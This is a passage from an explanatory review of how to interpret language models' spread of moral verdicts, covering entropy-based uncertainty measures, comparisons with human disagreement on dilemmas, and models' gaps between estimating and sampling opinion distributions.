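Their method suits a system that has to decide whether to ask the user for more detail. It is less suited to explaining a spread of verdicts, because the entropy of a question's interpretations can exceed the entropy of its verdicts. Eight equally likely interpretations have an entropy of 3 bits, while a choice between two verdicts has at most 1. If breaking the promise is permissible under all eight interpretations, the ambiguity adds nothing to the spread, and an answer-based method correctly gives zero.

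### Feeding answers back to the model

Yadkori and colleagues (2024) published a method that estimates a model's epistemic uncertainty from its own answers. *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (Sharma and David, 2025) adapts the method to computer code and describes how it works. The researcher asks a question, adds the answer to the prompt and asks again, then calculates the mutual information between successive answers. If earlier answers influence later ones, the researcher infers that the model was unsure of the truth. If the answers vary independently, the researcher attributes the variation to the question, which may have several valid answers.

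Suppose a user applies this to the promise. If an undecided speaker answers afresh each time, the first answer doesn't affect the second, so the mutual information is zero and the method gives no epistemic uncertainty. If the same confident speaker answers throughout each conversation, the first answer fully determines the second, and the method gives 0.971 bits of epistemic uncertainty. These results are the opposite of what the two readings would suggest, since only the undecided speaker is unsure.

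The table compares the methods, assuming that retraining reproduces the same kind of speakers and that factual clarifications don't change the verdicts.

| Method | One undecided speaker who answers afresh | Confident speakers who persist |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained models | 0.971 bits aleatoric | 0.971 bits aleatoric |
| Factual clarifications | 0.971 bits epistemic | 0.971 bits epistemic |
| Feeding answers back | 0.971 bits aleatoric | 0.971 bits epistemic |

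Only feeding answers back distinguishes the two cases, because it is a form of the within-conversation test. It shares that test's weakness, since a model that merely copies earlier answers will also show dependence. For the urn that starts with three "permissible" balls and two "wrong" ones, the mutual information between the first two answers is 0.020 bits. For the leaning speakers it is 0.297 bits, which is below the 0.502 bits between a verdict and its speaker because one answer only partly identifies the speaker.

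On a moral question, the prompt should also state whose earlier verdict it includes. If the verdict came from another person, a model that has learned that people divide 60/40 has no reason to change its forecast of the next person's verdict, so this version tests what the model has learned about people. If the verdict was the model's own, an assistant has a good reason to repeat it to avoid contradicting itself, so this version mostly tests consistency.

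### Predicting pairs of human verdicts

Johnson and colleagues' pair-prediction method takes both answers from people. A second verdict on the same dilemma helps to show, as a single verdict can't, whether a prediction of 60% is the true share for each dilemma or an average over dilemmas that the model can't tell apart.

The estimate comes from how much seeing one person's verdict changes the model's prediction of another's. If the model gives verdict y a probability of p(y) beforehand, and p(y | y) after seeing one person choose y, the estimated epistemic variance is

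V = p(y) × (p(y | y) − p(y))

Suppose the model predicts that 60% of people will call the promise permissible, and raises this to 85% when given one person's verdict of "permissible". V is then 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, the same as the variance between the leaning speakers, but it now measures the model's uncertainty about how people divide instead of disagreement between speakers. This is because q is now the share of people who say "permissible", which varies among dilemmas the model doesn't distinguish. If the prediction stays at 60%, V is zero, and the model has no uncertainty about the 60/40 split.

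If the model is calibrated on pairs, V also limits its prediction error. Johnson and colleagues prove that the prediction differs from the true share by √(V/β) or more in at most a fraction β of cases. With V = 0.0025 and β = 0.05, the true share is within about 22 points of the prediction at least 95% of the time. With V = 0.15 and the same β, the limit exceeds 100 points, so it gives no information.

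In tests on ambiguous images, each labelled by more than 50 people, the better of two pair-trained models estimated its average squared error, summed over the ten labels, at 0.054, when the true figure was 0.052. An ensemble of eight networks estimated its error at 0.014 when it was 0.053. The networks tended to make the same mistakes, so their agreement was misleading. The same could happen to an ensemble of retrained language models if they had all learned from the same unrepresentative forum.

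To apply this to moral verdicts, a researcher would need at least two independent human verdicts on each of many dilemmas, and a model they can train. The result would describe how well that model predicts what people think. An assistant could have a V of zero because it predicts exactly how people divide over the promise, and still be unable to tell which side is right.

### Why single labels don't teach a model its own uncertainty

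Some methods are meant to avoid the need for pairs by training a model to output a range of possible probabilities, with a weight on each. A narrow range around 0.6 would indicate little uncertainty that people divide 60/40, and a wide range would indicate more. As Johnson and colleagues note, Bengs and colleagues proved in 2022 and 2023 that many such methods don't give a model an incentive to report its uncertainty faithfully.

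The promise example shows two ways this can go wrong when each dilemma has one verdict. If training averages the range first and then scores the resulting probability, only the average matters. A model that puts all its weight on 0.6 has a loss of 0.971 bits per verdict, and so does one that puts 62.5% of its weight on 0.9 and 37.5% on 0.1. Training therefore doesn't favor a range that reflects the model's actual uncertainty. The same obstacle prevents single answers from identifying a crowd. If training instead scores each probability in the range separately and then averages the losses, the first model's loss is still 0.971 bits, but the second's is 1.66 bits. This rewards a model for reporting a single probability, however uncertain it is.

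### Objections to the entropy measures

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, accept the mathematics of the decomposition but argue that its terms are poor measures of uncertainty. Total entropy depends only on the average probability. A learner with no information about q might assign equal probability to every value from 0 to 1. Another might have enough information to narrow q to either 0 or 1, with equal probability. Total entropy is 1 bit for both, although the second learner has far more information.

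Mutual information even puts the two learners in the wrong order, at only 0.279 bits for the learner that knows nothing and 1 bit for the other. Wimmer and colleagues think a measure of epistemic uncertainty should be highest for complete ignorance, which seems right.

The objection does not hold when q describes the speakers in a crowd. If half the people are certain that the promise may be broken and half are certain that it may not, the population is more divided than one whose members range across every degree of confidence. Mutual information gives the first population a higher value, as a measure of disagreement should.

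They also criticise the conditional entropy, because a learner can only calculate it from its current beliefs. Suppose some members of an ensemble give "permissible" a probability of 0.9 and the others give it 0.1. The estimated aleatoric uncertainty is then 0.469 bits. If people actually divide 60/40, the true figure is 0.971 bits, and if they all agree, it is zero. The estimate can therefore be too low or too high, and it is least reliable when the learner has little information.

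Small ensembles can also miss epistemic uncertainty. Wimmer and colleagues note that most ensembles have only five to ten members because each takes a lot of computation to train. If 60% of retrained copies would always say "permissible" and 40% would always say "wrong", the members of a five-model ensemble would all agree about 9% of the time. In those cases, the researcher would find no epistemic uncertainty.

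Mutual information also makes it hard to compare dilemmas. Take two equally common kinds of speaker whose probabilities of saying "permissible" differ by ten percentage points. Mutual information is 0.007 bits if the probabilities are 55% and 45%, but 0.021 bits, almost three times as much, if they are 95% and 85%, although the variance between speakers is the same. A study could therefore find more "disagreement" on nearly settled moral questions than on open ones even if the gaps between speakers were identical. Wimmer and colleagues argue that shifting a range of beliefs without widening it should leave epistemic uncertainty unchanged.

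### Objections to the distinction

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) argues that the problem lies in the distinction itself, because two words have to cover too many quantities. Researchers have used "aleatoric" for the randomness in the training data, the randomness in the data used for evaluation, the conditional entropy, and the uncertainty that would remain in a model's predictions after unlimited new data. In the promise example, the forum posts in the training data might divide 70/30 and a survey used for evaluation 50/50, while the model's predictions might settle at a third split after unlimited new data. A paper could report any of these as the aleatoric uncertainty of the question.

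On one view, the epistemic term only estimates the uncertainty that new data would remove, the aleatoric term only estimates the uncertainty that would remain, and these estimates can be far off. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) disputes in its title the usual assumption that epistemic uncertainty is the part that more data can reduce.

Bickford Smith and colleagues propose starting from the decision someone has to make and the loss from each mistake. Uncertainty is then the expected loss of the best available choice. If the task is to state a probability and the loss is −log₂ of the probability given to the true answer, this uncertainty is entropy. If the task is to give a single number and the loss is the squared error, it is variance.

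An adviser on the promise faces different losses. Suppose that breaking a promise wrongly is three times as bad as keeping one unnecessarily, so the losses are 3 and 1. If there is a 60% chance that breaking the promise is permissible, advising the user to break it has an expected loss of 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, and advising the user to keep it has an expected loss of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so the adviser should recommend keeping it. Measured by expected loss, uncertainty is greatest when the probability is 75%, because the two choices are then equally bad, whereas entropy is greatest at 50%. A 60/40 split may therefore justify a fairly clear recommendation, even if it reflects the adviser's own uncertainty.

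### Is any moral uncertainty irreducible?

Hou and colleagues define aleatoric uncertainty as the entropy of the true distribution of answers. Suppose the promise question has a correct answer that follows from the facts and the true moral theory. The true distribution then puts all its weight on that answer, so its entropy is zero and all 0.971 bits are epistemic. This holds even though people divide 60/40, just as a digit of √2 isn't random even if people guess it differently.

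Some uncertainty could remain even if we knew the true moral theory. The user's description might omit facts that matter. There may also be borderline cases in which an act is neither clearly permissible nor clearly wrong, much as some people are neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall.

More data might not reduce the epistemic part of the uncertainty either. Without agreed correct answers to learn from, a model trained on ten times as many forum threads would better estimate how people's verdicts divide, but might be no closer to the correct verdict. Good arguments might help, if the model can recognise them.

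If a moral question has no correct answer, what the 60/40 split shows depends on why. Perhaps an act is permissible only relative to some moral standard. The question is then incomplete, like the one about the president, and naming the standard removes the uncertainty. Or perhaps a moral verdict expresses an attitude instead of stating a fact. The model would then have no moral fact to be ignorant of, but an assistant could still be torn, as a person who knows everything relevant about two jobs may be unable to choose between them. In that case, the split could be the model's own uncertainty without being epistemic in the usual sense.

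A researcher can avoid these questions by asking the model to predict the verdict of a randomly chosen person. The 60/40 division is then irreducible whether or not morality has correct answers, and epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about that division. But the division is irreducible only when the model has no information about whose verdict it is predicting. Wimmer and colleagues count an input that doesn't determine the answer as a source of aleatoric uncertainty, and here the input doesn't identify the person. If it included enough about the person to predict their probability of saying "permissible", the entropy of the verdict would fall from 0.971 bits to zero in a population of confident people, and to 0.469 bits in a population like the leaning speakers.

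## Does the spread follow how divided people are?

A model's spread of verdicts could be wider on questions that divide people more, or the model could give each verdict exactly as often as people do. The MoralChoice survey gives some support to the first, weaker claim, since most of the models it tested had wide spreads on the dilemmas its researchers considered ambiguous. Testing either claim properly requires data on how people's verdicts divide on each dilemma, which the survey lacks.

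### Two measures of a match

*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses one measure for each claim. Let p be the share of people who say "permissible" on a question, and p̂ the model's probability of saying it. Variance correlation is the correlation, across questions, between p(1 − p) and p̂(1 − p̂). Distribution distance is the average of |p − p̂|. A 20/80 split and an 80/20 split have the same variance, 0.16, so swapping one for the other doesn't change the correlation, but the distance between them is 0.6.

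The table applies both measures to four invented models and three questions.

| | Broken promise | Kind lie | Keeping a lost wallet | Variance correlation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 80% | 5% | | |
| Reversed model | 40% | 20% | 95% | 1 | 0.57 |
| Always evenly split | 50% | 50% | 50% | undefined | 0.28 |
| Always gives the majority verdict | 100% | 100% | 0% | undefined | 0.22 |
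| Overconfident model | 80% | 95% | 1% | 0.93 | 0.13 |

The reversed model has a perfect correlation even though it always takes the wrong side. The model that always gives the majority verdict has no spread, yet it is closer to people than the one that always splits evenly. A moderate distance is therefore weak evidence that a model's spread follows human disagreement. It helps to compare published distances with those of these two simple models.

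### Moral dilemmas

The largest direct comparison is *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, which uses 1,618 dilemmas posted on Reddit between July and December 2024, averaging 32 human verdicts each. The researchers used GPT-4o mini to rewrite every post without the forum's characteristic language. To limit the effect of memorised threads, they kept only the 7.2% of rewrites that GPT-4o mini never identified as coming from the forum. Ten models, including o1 and o3-mini, then judged each dilemma at temperature 1, once for each human verdict.

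The average distance was 0.25 for the GPT models and 0.28 for the Claude models. Combining answers from all the models reduced it to 0.22. The models' verdicts were close to people's when at least 90% of commenters agreed, but when commenters were almost evenly split, the distance rose to about 0.34 for the GPT models. The models also gave a narrower range of reasons. Their ten most common values made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people's ten most common. The researchers call the mismatch in verdicts and values the pluralistic moral gap.

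If the distance between a model's verdicts and people's grows with disagreement, that doesn't by itself show how the model's spread changes. A model that always gives the majority verdict has a distance of 0.05 when 95% of people agree and 0.45 when 55% do. According to the preprint of *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, the dilemmas were distributed almost evenly across levels of consensus. If so, a model that always gave the majority verdict would have an average distance of about 0.25, as would one that always split its verdicts evenly. The GPT models did no better on average than either of these.

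On the most divided dilemmas, a model that always gave one verdict would have a distance of about 0.5. The GPT models' distance of 0.34 would fit a model that gives the same verdict every time on two-thirds of these dilemmas and splits evenly on the rest. The researchers report that even the best models often settled on one verdict, usually "acceptable", according to the preprint. (The preprint counts 63% of the human verdicts as favourable to the narrator and 27% as unfavourable, but the published version reverses these figures.) The models' frequencies don't equal the human shares, but the models' verdicts could still be more spread out on contested dilemmas than on settled ones.

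The researchers brought the models' verdicts much closer to people's by prompting the models with values. For each answer, they drew a few of the values people mention on the same topic and told the model to judge with those in mind. This reduced the average distance from 0.22 to 0.08, and from 0.31 to 0.05 on the most divided dilemmas. The 0.05 is surprisingly low because, with 32 answers per dilemma, even a model whose probabilities exactly equalled the observed shares would miss by about 0.07 on average from sampling error alone. Personas with only an age and a gender did no better than ordinary prompts. A mixture of outlooks can evidently produce human-like splits, but here the researchers supplied the mixture.

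Newer models were also too decisive in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, which compared 22 models with 132 people on 20 dilemmas. People split between 30/70 and 70/30 on 60% of the dilemmas, while the Claude 4.5 and GPT models split that evenly on at most 20%. The table gives the distance for some of the models and how often each fell in the same category as the people: for breaking the rule, against it, or close to even.

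| Model | Distance | Same category as people |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.24 | 60% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.25 | 30% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.27 | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.31 | 50% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.41 | 45% |

A model that always split its verdicts evenly would have a distance of at most 0.32 on these dilemmas, and 11 of the 22 models did worse. Llama 2 split widely about as often as people did, but it matched their category no more often than random guessing among the three categories would. The researchers attribute its wide spread to noise. The human shares in this survey are rough because each participant saw only one of four versions of a dilemma, leaving about 33 people per version and a standard error of around nine percentage points.

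### Reasoning and annotator disagreement

Writing out some reasoning could help a model consider how other people see a question, or it could push the model towards a single answer. Ni and colleagues tested this on texts that several people had labelled for hate speech or emotion, and on preferences between chatbot replies. They compared five DeepSeek-R1 models with ordinary assistants built on the same base models. The largest R1 model was trained to reason on problems with checkable answers, and the four smaller ones learned to imitate its reasoning. For the main results, they asked each model what percentage of annotators would choose a label, rather than collecting repeated answers from it.

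The table gives the average distance on texts where the minority made up at least a third of the annotators. The prompt included no worked examples.

| Task | Ordinary models, no reasoning | Ordinary models, written reasoning | R1 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot preference | 0.272 | 0.202 | 0.240 |
| Hate speech | 0.233 | 0.207 | 0.222 |
| Positive emotion | 0.294 | 0.237 | 0.260 |
| Negative emotion | 0.279 | 0.217 | 0.261 |
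| Ambiguous emotion | 0.223 | 0.193 | 0.246 |

Ni and colleagues conclude that R1-style training harms predictions of disagreement, since the R1 models won only 18% of the paired comparisons on such texts. The table suggests that this depends on the prompt and on which models they are compared with. The R1 models did worse than ordinary models that wrote out their reasoning, but on four of the five tasks they did better than ordinary models that didn't. When the prompt included worked examples, they did worse than ordinary models that didn't write out their reasoning on four of the five tasks. Forcing the R1 models to reason for longer rarely made a significant difference.

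These averages are all unimpressive. When the minority is at least a third, guessing 50% every time would be off by at most 0.167, which is less than every figure in the table.

The damage also seems to affect the stronger claim more than the weaker one. On a random sample of texts, the variance correlation averaged 0.12 to 0.36, depending on the task, for ordinary models with written reasoning, and 0.12 to 0.37 for the R1 models. Both kinds of model predicted, to a modest degree, which texts would divide people.

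To look for a cause, Ni and colleagues read the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 and its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, for 40 texts on which their predictions differed. In 85% of cases, R1's output focused on the labelling guidelines, as if everyone would apply them the same way, while V3's took into account that annotators have different backgrounds. For the promise, R1's approach would be to work out whether breaking it is permissible and then predict that most people would agree.

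### Disagreement among models

Models tend to disagree with one another about the same texts that divide people. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) took 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies and asked a yes/no question about each text, such as whether it concerned taxes. Thirteen models answered, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and so did the three researchers, working separately. The models' disagreement on a text was measured as 2p(1 − p), where p is the share that answered yes, so it is 0 when all agree and 0.5 when they divide evenly. It averaged about 0.08 on texts where the three researchers agreed and about 0.24 where they didn't.

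This result is about differences between models, and each model could still give the same answer every time. If eight models always answer yes and the other five always answer no, disagreement is 0.47, even though every model has an entropy of zero.

The researchers also ran seven open models ten times on each text at temperature 1. This test comes closer to the spread in the promise example. The table shows how often a model changed its answer at least once across the ten runs.

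| Model | Texts on which people agreed | Texts on which people disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 11.2% | 40.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.1% | 30.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 11.9% | 15.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1.0% | 6.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.1% | 3.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.9% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.0% | 1.9% |

The difference was statistically significant only for GPT-OSS, Llama and Qwen2.5 14B, so the weaker claim holds for those three on this task. The figures are a poor measure of the size of the spread, because a model that gives the same answer 95% of the time still has about a 40% chance of giving a different one at least once in ten runs. GPT-OSS could therefore have got its 40.6% while being far more decisive than the people.

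Three coders are also too few to show reliably which texts are contested. If 80% of a large population would answer yes, three people drawn from it will be unanimous 52% of the time. Some of the texts on which "people agreed" would have divided a larger group, so the true contrast may be larger than the table shows.

Nakamura and colleagues attribute much of the shared disagreement to ambiguity. On one task, they rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement among the three people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and most of the newer models also agreed more with the people. People may also disagree about the promise because the question leaves out facts, which would make one careful reader unsure too. A model's spread could then follow human disagreement because ambiguity causes both, even if the model doesn't represent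 other people's views.

### What the human split contains

People sometimes change their verdict when asked the same moral question again later. A 60/40 split in a population can therefore include some indecision within individuals, and a survey that asks each person once can't show how much. Single answers from a model are ambiguous in the same way.

The variance formula for speakers also applies to people, with one term for indecision within people and another for disagreement between them. The probability that two answers from the same person differ is twice the indecision term. Suppose 12% of people give a different verdict on the promise a month later. The indecision term is then 0.06, a quarter of the total variance of 0.24, and the other three-quarters is stable disagreement. If 48% gave a different verdict, indecision would account for all of the variance, and people's stable leanings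 would not differ. The calculation assumes that people don't remember their first answer, which would make them look more settled, and haven't since changed their minds for good reasons, which would make them look less settled.

None of the comparisons above uses repeated verdicts from the same people. The survey in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* still allows a partial breakdown of the variation in verdicts, because each participant judged many dilemmas. The researchers fitted a model in which the log-odds of choosing to break the rule depend on the dilemma, its version and the person's general willingness to break rules. The standard deviation was 1.25 between dilemmas and 0.55 between people. On an evenly split dilemma, a person one standard deviation more willing than average would choose to break the rule 63% of the time.

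Differences between dilemmas account for about 30% of the variance and general willingness for about 6%, by the usual calculation for such models, which sets the remaining variance at π²/3. The other 64% comes partly from people's views on particular dilemmas and partly from indecision, but separating the two would require asking people the same question twice. The survey also told participants to go with their gut feeling, which may have produced more indecision than careful thought would.

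Because general willingness has such a small share, it would produce a correlation of only about 0.07 between verdicts on two evenly split dilemmas, even if a language model imitated these people perfectly and kept the same person throughout each conversation. A test for simulated speakers would need around 1,700 paired conversations to detect that correlation. Verdicts on closely related questions, such as the promise and the kind lie, might correlate much more strongly, since the fitted model leaves out views that apply to some dilemmas but not others.

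With retest data, researchers could also compare two dilemmas that both split people 60/40, one on which people rarely change their verdict and one on which they often do. A model that reproduces the population's proportions should split 60/40 on both, while a model whose spread depends on how hard one person finds the question should have a wider spread on the dilemma where people often change their verdict.

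### What a match would show

If a model's spread closely followed human disagreement, either simulated speakers or a single agent's doubt could explain it. We would expect a positive variance correlation even from a single agent, because questions that divide people often have good arguments on both sides, and anyone who understands those arguments will tend to be less sure of the answer. Learning that thoughtful people disagree is also a reason for doubt.

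Exact equality is harder to explain by one agent's doubt. Imagine an agent that treats people's verdicts as evidence and thinks each person has a 55% chance of being right, independently of everyone else. If 60 people out of 100 say "permissible", the odds that they are right are

(0.55 / 0.45)²⁰ ≈ 55

to 1, so the agent should be about 98% confident, not 60%. Real verdicts aren't independent, since people influence one another, and with enough dependence the right confidence could be anywhere between 50% and 98%. For it to equal the human share on question after question would be quite a coincidence. If a model's frequencies did equal the human shares across many dilemmas, that would be evidence that it had learned the proportions from people.

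Even so, a model can learn proportions without simulating anyone. Ni and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a small text classifier, to predict the share of annotators who would choose a label. It reached a variance correlation of 0.55 on hate speech, compared with 0.46 for the best language model. DeBERTa takes in a text and outputs one number, so there is little reason to think it simulates a crowd of speakers or has doubts of its own.

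Developers can train language models to match people in the same way. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, used 1,506 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys of Americans, with the share of respondents who chose each answer. As in ordinary training, the loss was lowest when the model's probabilities equalled the shares in the data. Jo trained a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on 70% of the questions and tested it on questions left out of training. Jo scored the model by the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability would have to move, and how far along the answer scale, to turn the model's distribution into the respondents' distribution.

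| Method | Mean distance from people |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.22 |
| One temperature for all questions | 0.17 |
| Trained model, unseen questions | 0.13 |
| Best temperature for each question | 0.11 |

Choosing one temperature for all questions produced more than half as much improvement as training did. Changing the temperature cannot add a simulated speaker, so part of a match between the model's spread and human disagreement may come from the sampling setting alone. Choosing the best temperature for each question is not practical because it requires having the human answers in advance.

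Training, unlike temperature, can change which answer is most likely. But the loss depends only on the probabilities of the answers, so it would be equally low for a model that learned to imitate Americans in the right proportions and one that learned to predict percentages. Jo also found that improvement carried over to other topics only when people's opinions on the topics were related, as with politics and trust in institutions. Training on answers from the game show *Family Feud* made the model lose its creative abilities. The model was very small, and the data were survey opinions and quiz answers rather than moral dilemmas.

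A match also depends on which people the researcher compares with the model. The verdicts in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* come from people who chose to comment on one English-language forum and could read other comments before writing their own. In the context-sensitivity survey, 86% of participants had a European cultural background and 71% were under 35. The coders in the annotation study were three doctoral students, and paid crowd workers agreed with them less than most of the models did.

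A researcher who looks at enough populations will probably find one that splits 60/40 on a single question. A fairer test would name the population in advance, use many dilemmas, and check whether the model is closer to that population than to others. The population should also fit the explanation being tested. If a base model's spread comes from imitating the people who wrote its training text, its verdicts should match theirs, and a mismatch with a national survey would not count against that explanation.

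## Does the model's estimate of human disagreement match its own answers?

A researcher can ask about the promise in three ways. The verdict question, "Is it permissible?", produces the 60/40 split when asked in 100 new conversations. The percentage question, "What percentage of people would say it is permissible?", produces the model's estimate of how people divide. If the model gives a figure for every possible answer, researchers call the result a verbalized distribution. The confidence question, "How confident are you that it is permissible?", is about the model's own doubt.

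The readings of the 60/40 split predict different answers to the other two questions. The table assumes that the model's written figures are accurate, that the percentage question names the right population, and that the researcher asks each question in new conversations.

| Reading of the 60/40 split | Percentage question | Confidence question |
|---|---|---|
| One undecided speaker | Any figure | About 60% every time |
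| Confident speakers sampled from the public | About 60% | Near 100% in 60 conversations, near 0% in the other 40 |
| Copy of how people divide, by any mechanism | About 60% | No prediction |
| Noise | No prediction | No prediction |

If the model's percentage estimate is also 60%, that is only weak evidence that it is simulating human disagreement, because an undecided speaker may expect other people to be divided too. People also tend to overestimate how many others share their views (the false consensus effect), and *People will agree what I think* (2024) investigates this effect in language models. If the model based its estimate on its own verdicts, the two would match whether the spread came from indecision or simulated disagreement.

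A mismatch can be more informative than a match. Suppose the model answers "permissible" 95 times out of 100 but estimates that 60% of people would give that answer. If its answers were random draws from a public with that split, fewer than one in a trillion sets of 100 would contain 95 or more "permissible" answers. The model's answers are therefore not a random sample of the public it describes.

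The model's answers could still be a sample of some narrower group, such as the versions of the Assistant that survive post-training, or a sharpened version of a 60/40 split. Sampling at a temperature of about 0.14 turns a 60/40 split between one-word answers into 95/5. The ideal form of preference training does the same if 60% of raters prefer "permissible" and β is about 0.16. A small gap between the model's estimate and its answers is weak evidence of a real difference, because 100 answers give only a rough estimate of the split.

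### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) is the main source on the gap between what models can describe and what they can simulate. It compares three ways of getting a distribution of opinions from a model: reading the probabilities of the option letters, instructing the model to write a sequence of 30 answers (such as ABBBAABDD), and asking it to write a percentage for each option.

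The first test used a biased coin. The prompt gave the coin's probability of landing heads, so the task required no knowledge of people. Yet the probability the model assigned to "H" as the next token was often far from the stated figure. The model came much closer when it generated a sequence of 30 flips or wrote the percentages. A model's answer probabilities can therefore misrepresent a distribution even when the prompt contains it.

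Meister and colleagues then tested five models, all now old, on survey questions about American opinion, international values and interest in 235 books. A few questions were about morality, such as whether drinking alcohol is morally acceptable. In Japan 67% of respondents said it was, compared with 1% in Pakistan, so the percentage question needs to name a population.

The prompts asked for the views of a group, such as Democrats, and some also included the group's answers to five similar questions. The table gives the average distance between the estimated and real shares of the group choosing each answer. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between those shares.

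| Model | Written percentages | Sequence of 30 answers | Letter probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | not reported |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | not reported |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

Assigning every option the same probability would give a distance of 0.363, so the letter probabilities did worse than a guess that ignores the question. GPT-4's main problem was that its probabilities were too concentrated. Its distance fell from 0.550 to 0.273 when the researchers chose the temperature that best fitted the human answers. The same adjustment lowered Llama's distance only to 0.469, so its probabilities must have had other errors too.

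Meister and colleagues define the knowledge-to-simulation gap as

gap = (distance of the sequence / distance of the percentages) − 1

The gap ranged from 9% for GPT-3.5 to 44% for Claude Opus. Part of it comes from the short sequences, because even 30 perfect draws from the true distribution would differ from that distribution by 0.115 on average. If this sampling error combines with the error in the percentages as independent errors usually do, it would produce a gap of about 8% for GPT-3.5 and 12% for Claude Opus. By this rough calculation, sampling error could explain most of GPT-3.5's gap but only about a quarter of Claude Opus's.

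The written percentages weren't especially accurate either. On American opinion and books, GPT-4's estimates had an average distance of 0.204 from the groups' actual answers, compared with 0.250 for crowd workers estimating the same groups. Meister and colleagues call this result unpromising, since people are known to be poor at guessing what the other political party thinks.

### Models as dice

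Later studies found similar failures on simpler tasks. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, researchers asked a model 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it chose 42 in 78% of its replies. When they asked for a coin flip, it gave heads 85% of the time. When they forbade 42, it chose 37 in 52% of its replies. Models from five other families also favoured particular numbers.

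*Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) tested 11 models on sampling from a range of statistical distributions. When each sample came from a separate request, 10 failed every test. They did somewhat better when they wrote many samples in one context, where they could correct for earlier samples.

This correction is a problem for any study that collects repeated verdicts in one conversation. After five "permissible" answers in a row, a model matching its answers to a 60/40 split may write "wrong" to restore the balance. Its answers would then differ from one another more often than chance predicts, which could hide the correlation a persistent speaker would otherwise produce.

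Poor sampling also limits what we can infer when a model's answers split 95/5 but it estimates that people split 60/40. The mismatch shows that the answers aren't a faithful sample of people's views, but not that the model is 95% sure. The model might be predicting a random person's answer and still favour one answer far too often, as it does with 42.

A researcher could test whether the model's poor sampling explains the gap by telling it, in 100 new conversations, to answer "permissible" with 60% probability and "wrong" with 40%. If the answers still split 95/5, poor sampling is enough to explain the original gap. If they split about 60/40, the gap needs another explanation, such as a firm view.

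Meister and colleagues recommend having the model write percentages and using a separate program to draw answers from them. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) notes that letting a model write and run code can reduce its bias. Sampling with software may simulate people better, but the resulting 60/40 split would come from the model's estimate and a random number generator, so it wouldn't show why the model's unaided answers vary.

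Poor performance on these tasks isn't evidence against simulated speakers in base models. When a base model continues a forum thread, the sampling software makes the random choice, so the model doesn't have to follow an instruction to be random.

### Different favourite answers

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, examined whether the letter probabilities, which they call the behaviour distribution, favour the same answer as the written percentages, which they call the knowledge distribution. They gave three post-trained open models questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes to subjects such as family, religion and politics.

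When the prompt asked for the answer of a typical respondent from a particular country, the two distributions' most likely answers differed on 37% of questions, averaged over the three models. The table gives results for prompts that named no country. Entropy is divided by its maximum, so 1 means an even split, and the brackets show the two-answer split with the same entropy.

| | Same most likely answer | Entropy of letter probabilities | Entropy of written percentages |
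|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 68.1% | 0.168 (98/2) | 0.854 (72/28) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61.1% | 0.514 (89/11) | 0.827 (74/26) |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 56.2% | 0.415 (92/8) | 0.871 (71/29) |

The average entropy of people's answers was 0.766, equivalent to a 78/22 split. Compared with that, the written percentages were a little too even and the letter probabilities much too concentrated. This resembles the case in which a model answers 95/5 but estimates that people split 60/40.

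Concentration alone can't explain why a model's most likely answer differs from the top answer in its estimate of human opinion, because concentration leaves the most likely answer unchanged. A bias towards a particular option letter can change it, and so can preference training if the raters prefer an answer that is less common among the public. Some of the mismatches may also be trivial if the estimate barely separates the options, as when a model writes 26%, 25%, 25% and 24% for four options.

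The written percentages improved on the letter probabilities in how widely they spread the answers, but they weren't noticeably better at identifying people's most common answer. With country prompts, Liu and colleagues scored the most likely answer in each distribution from 0 to 1, giving partial credit for a nearby point on the answer scale. The written percentages scored 0.77 to 0.81 and the letter probabilities 0.75 to 0.81.

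The study used opinion questions rather than moral dilemmas, and some of its prompts named a country. Even without a country, the prompt for the letter probabilities asked the model to simulate an answer, and the prompt for the percentages asked it to rely on its understanding of how people may respond. The study therefore tests whether a model's simulated answers match its estimate of how people answer. An assistant answering as itself might depart more from that estimate, because it isn't told to imitate anyone.

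The difference in spread also appears in a larger comparison of six models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On the three sets of questions that Meister and colleagues used, entropy averaged 0.32 for letter probabilities, 0.85 for written percentages and 0.75 for people. All six models had post-training, so the comparison provides no evidence about base models, where simulated speakers are most plausible.

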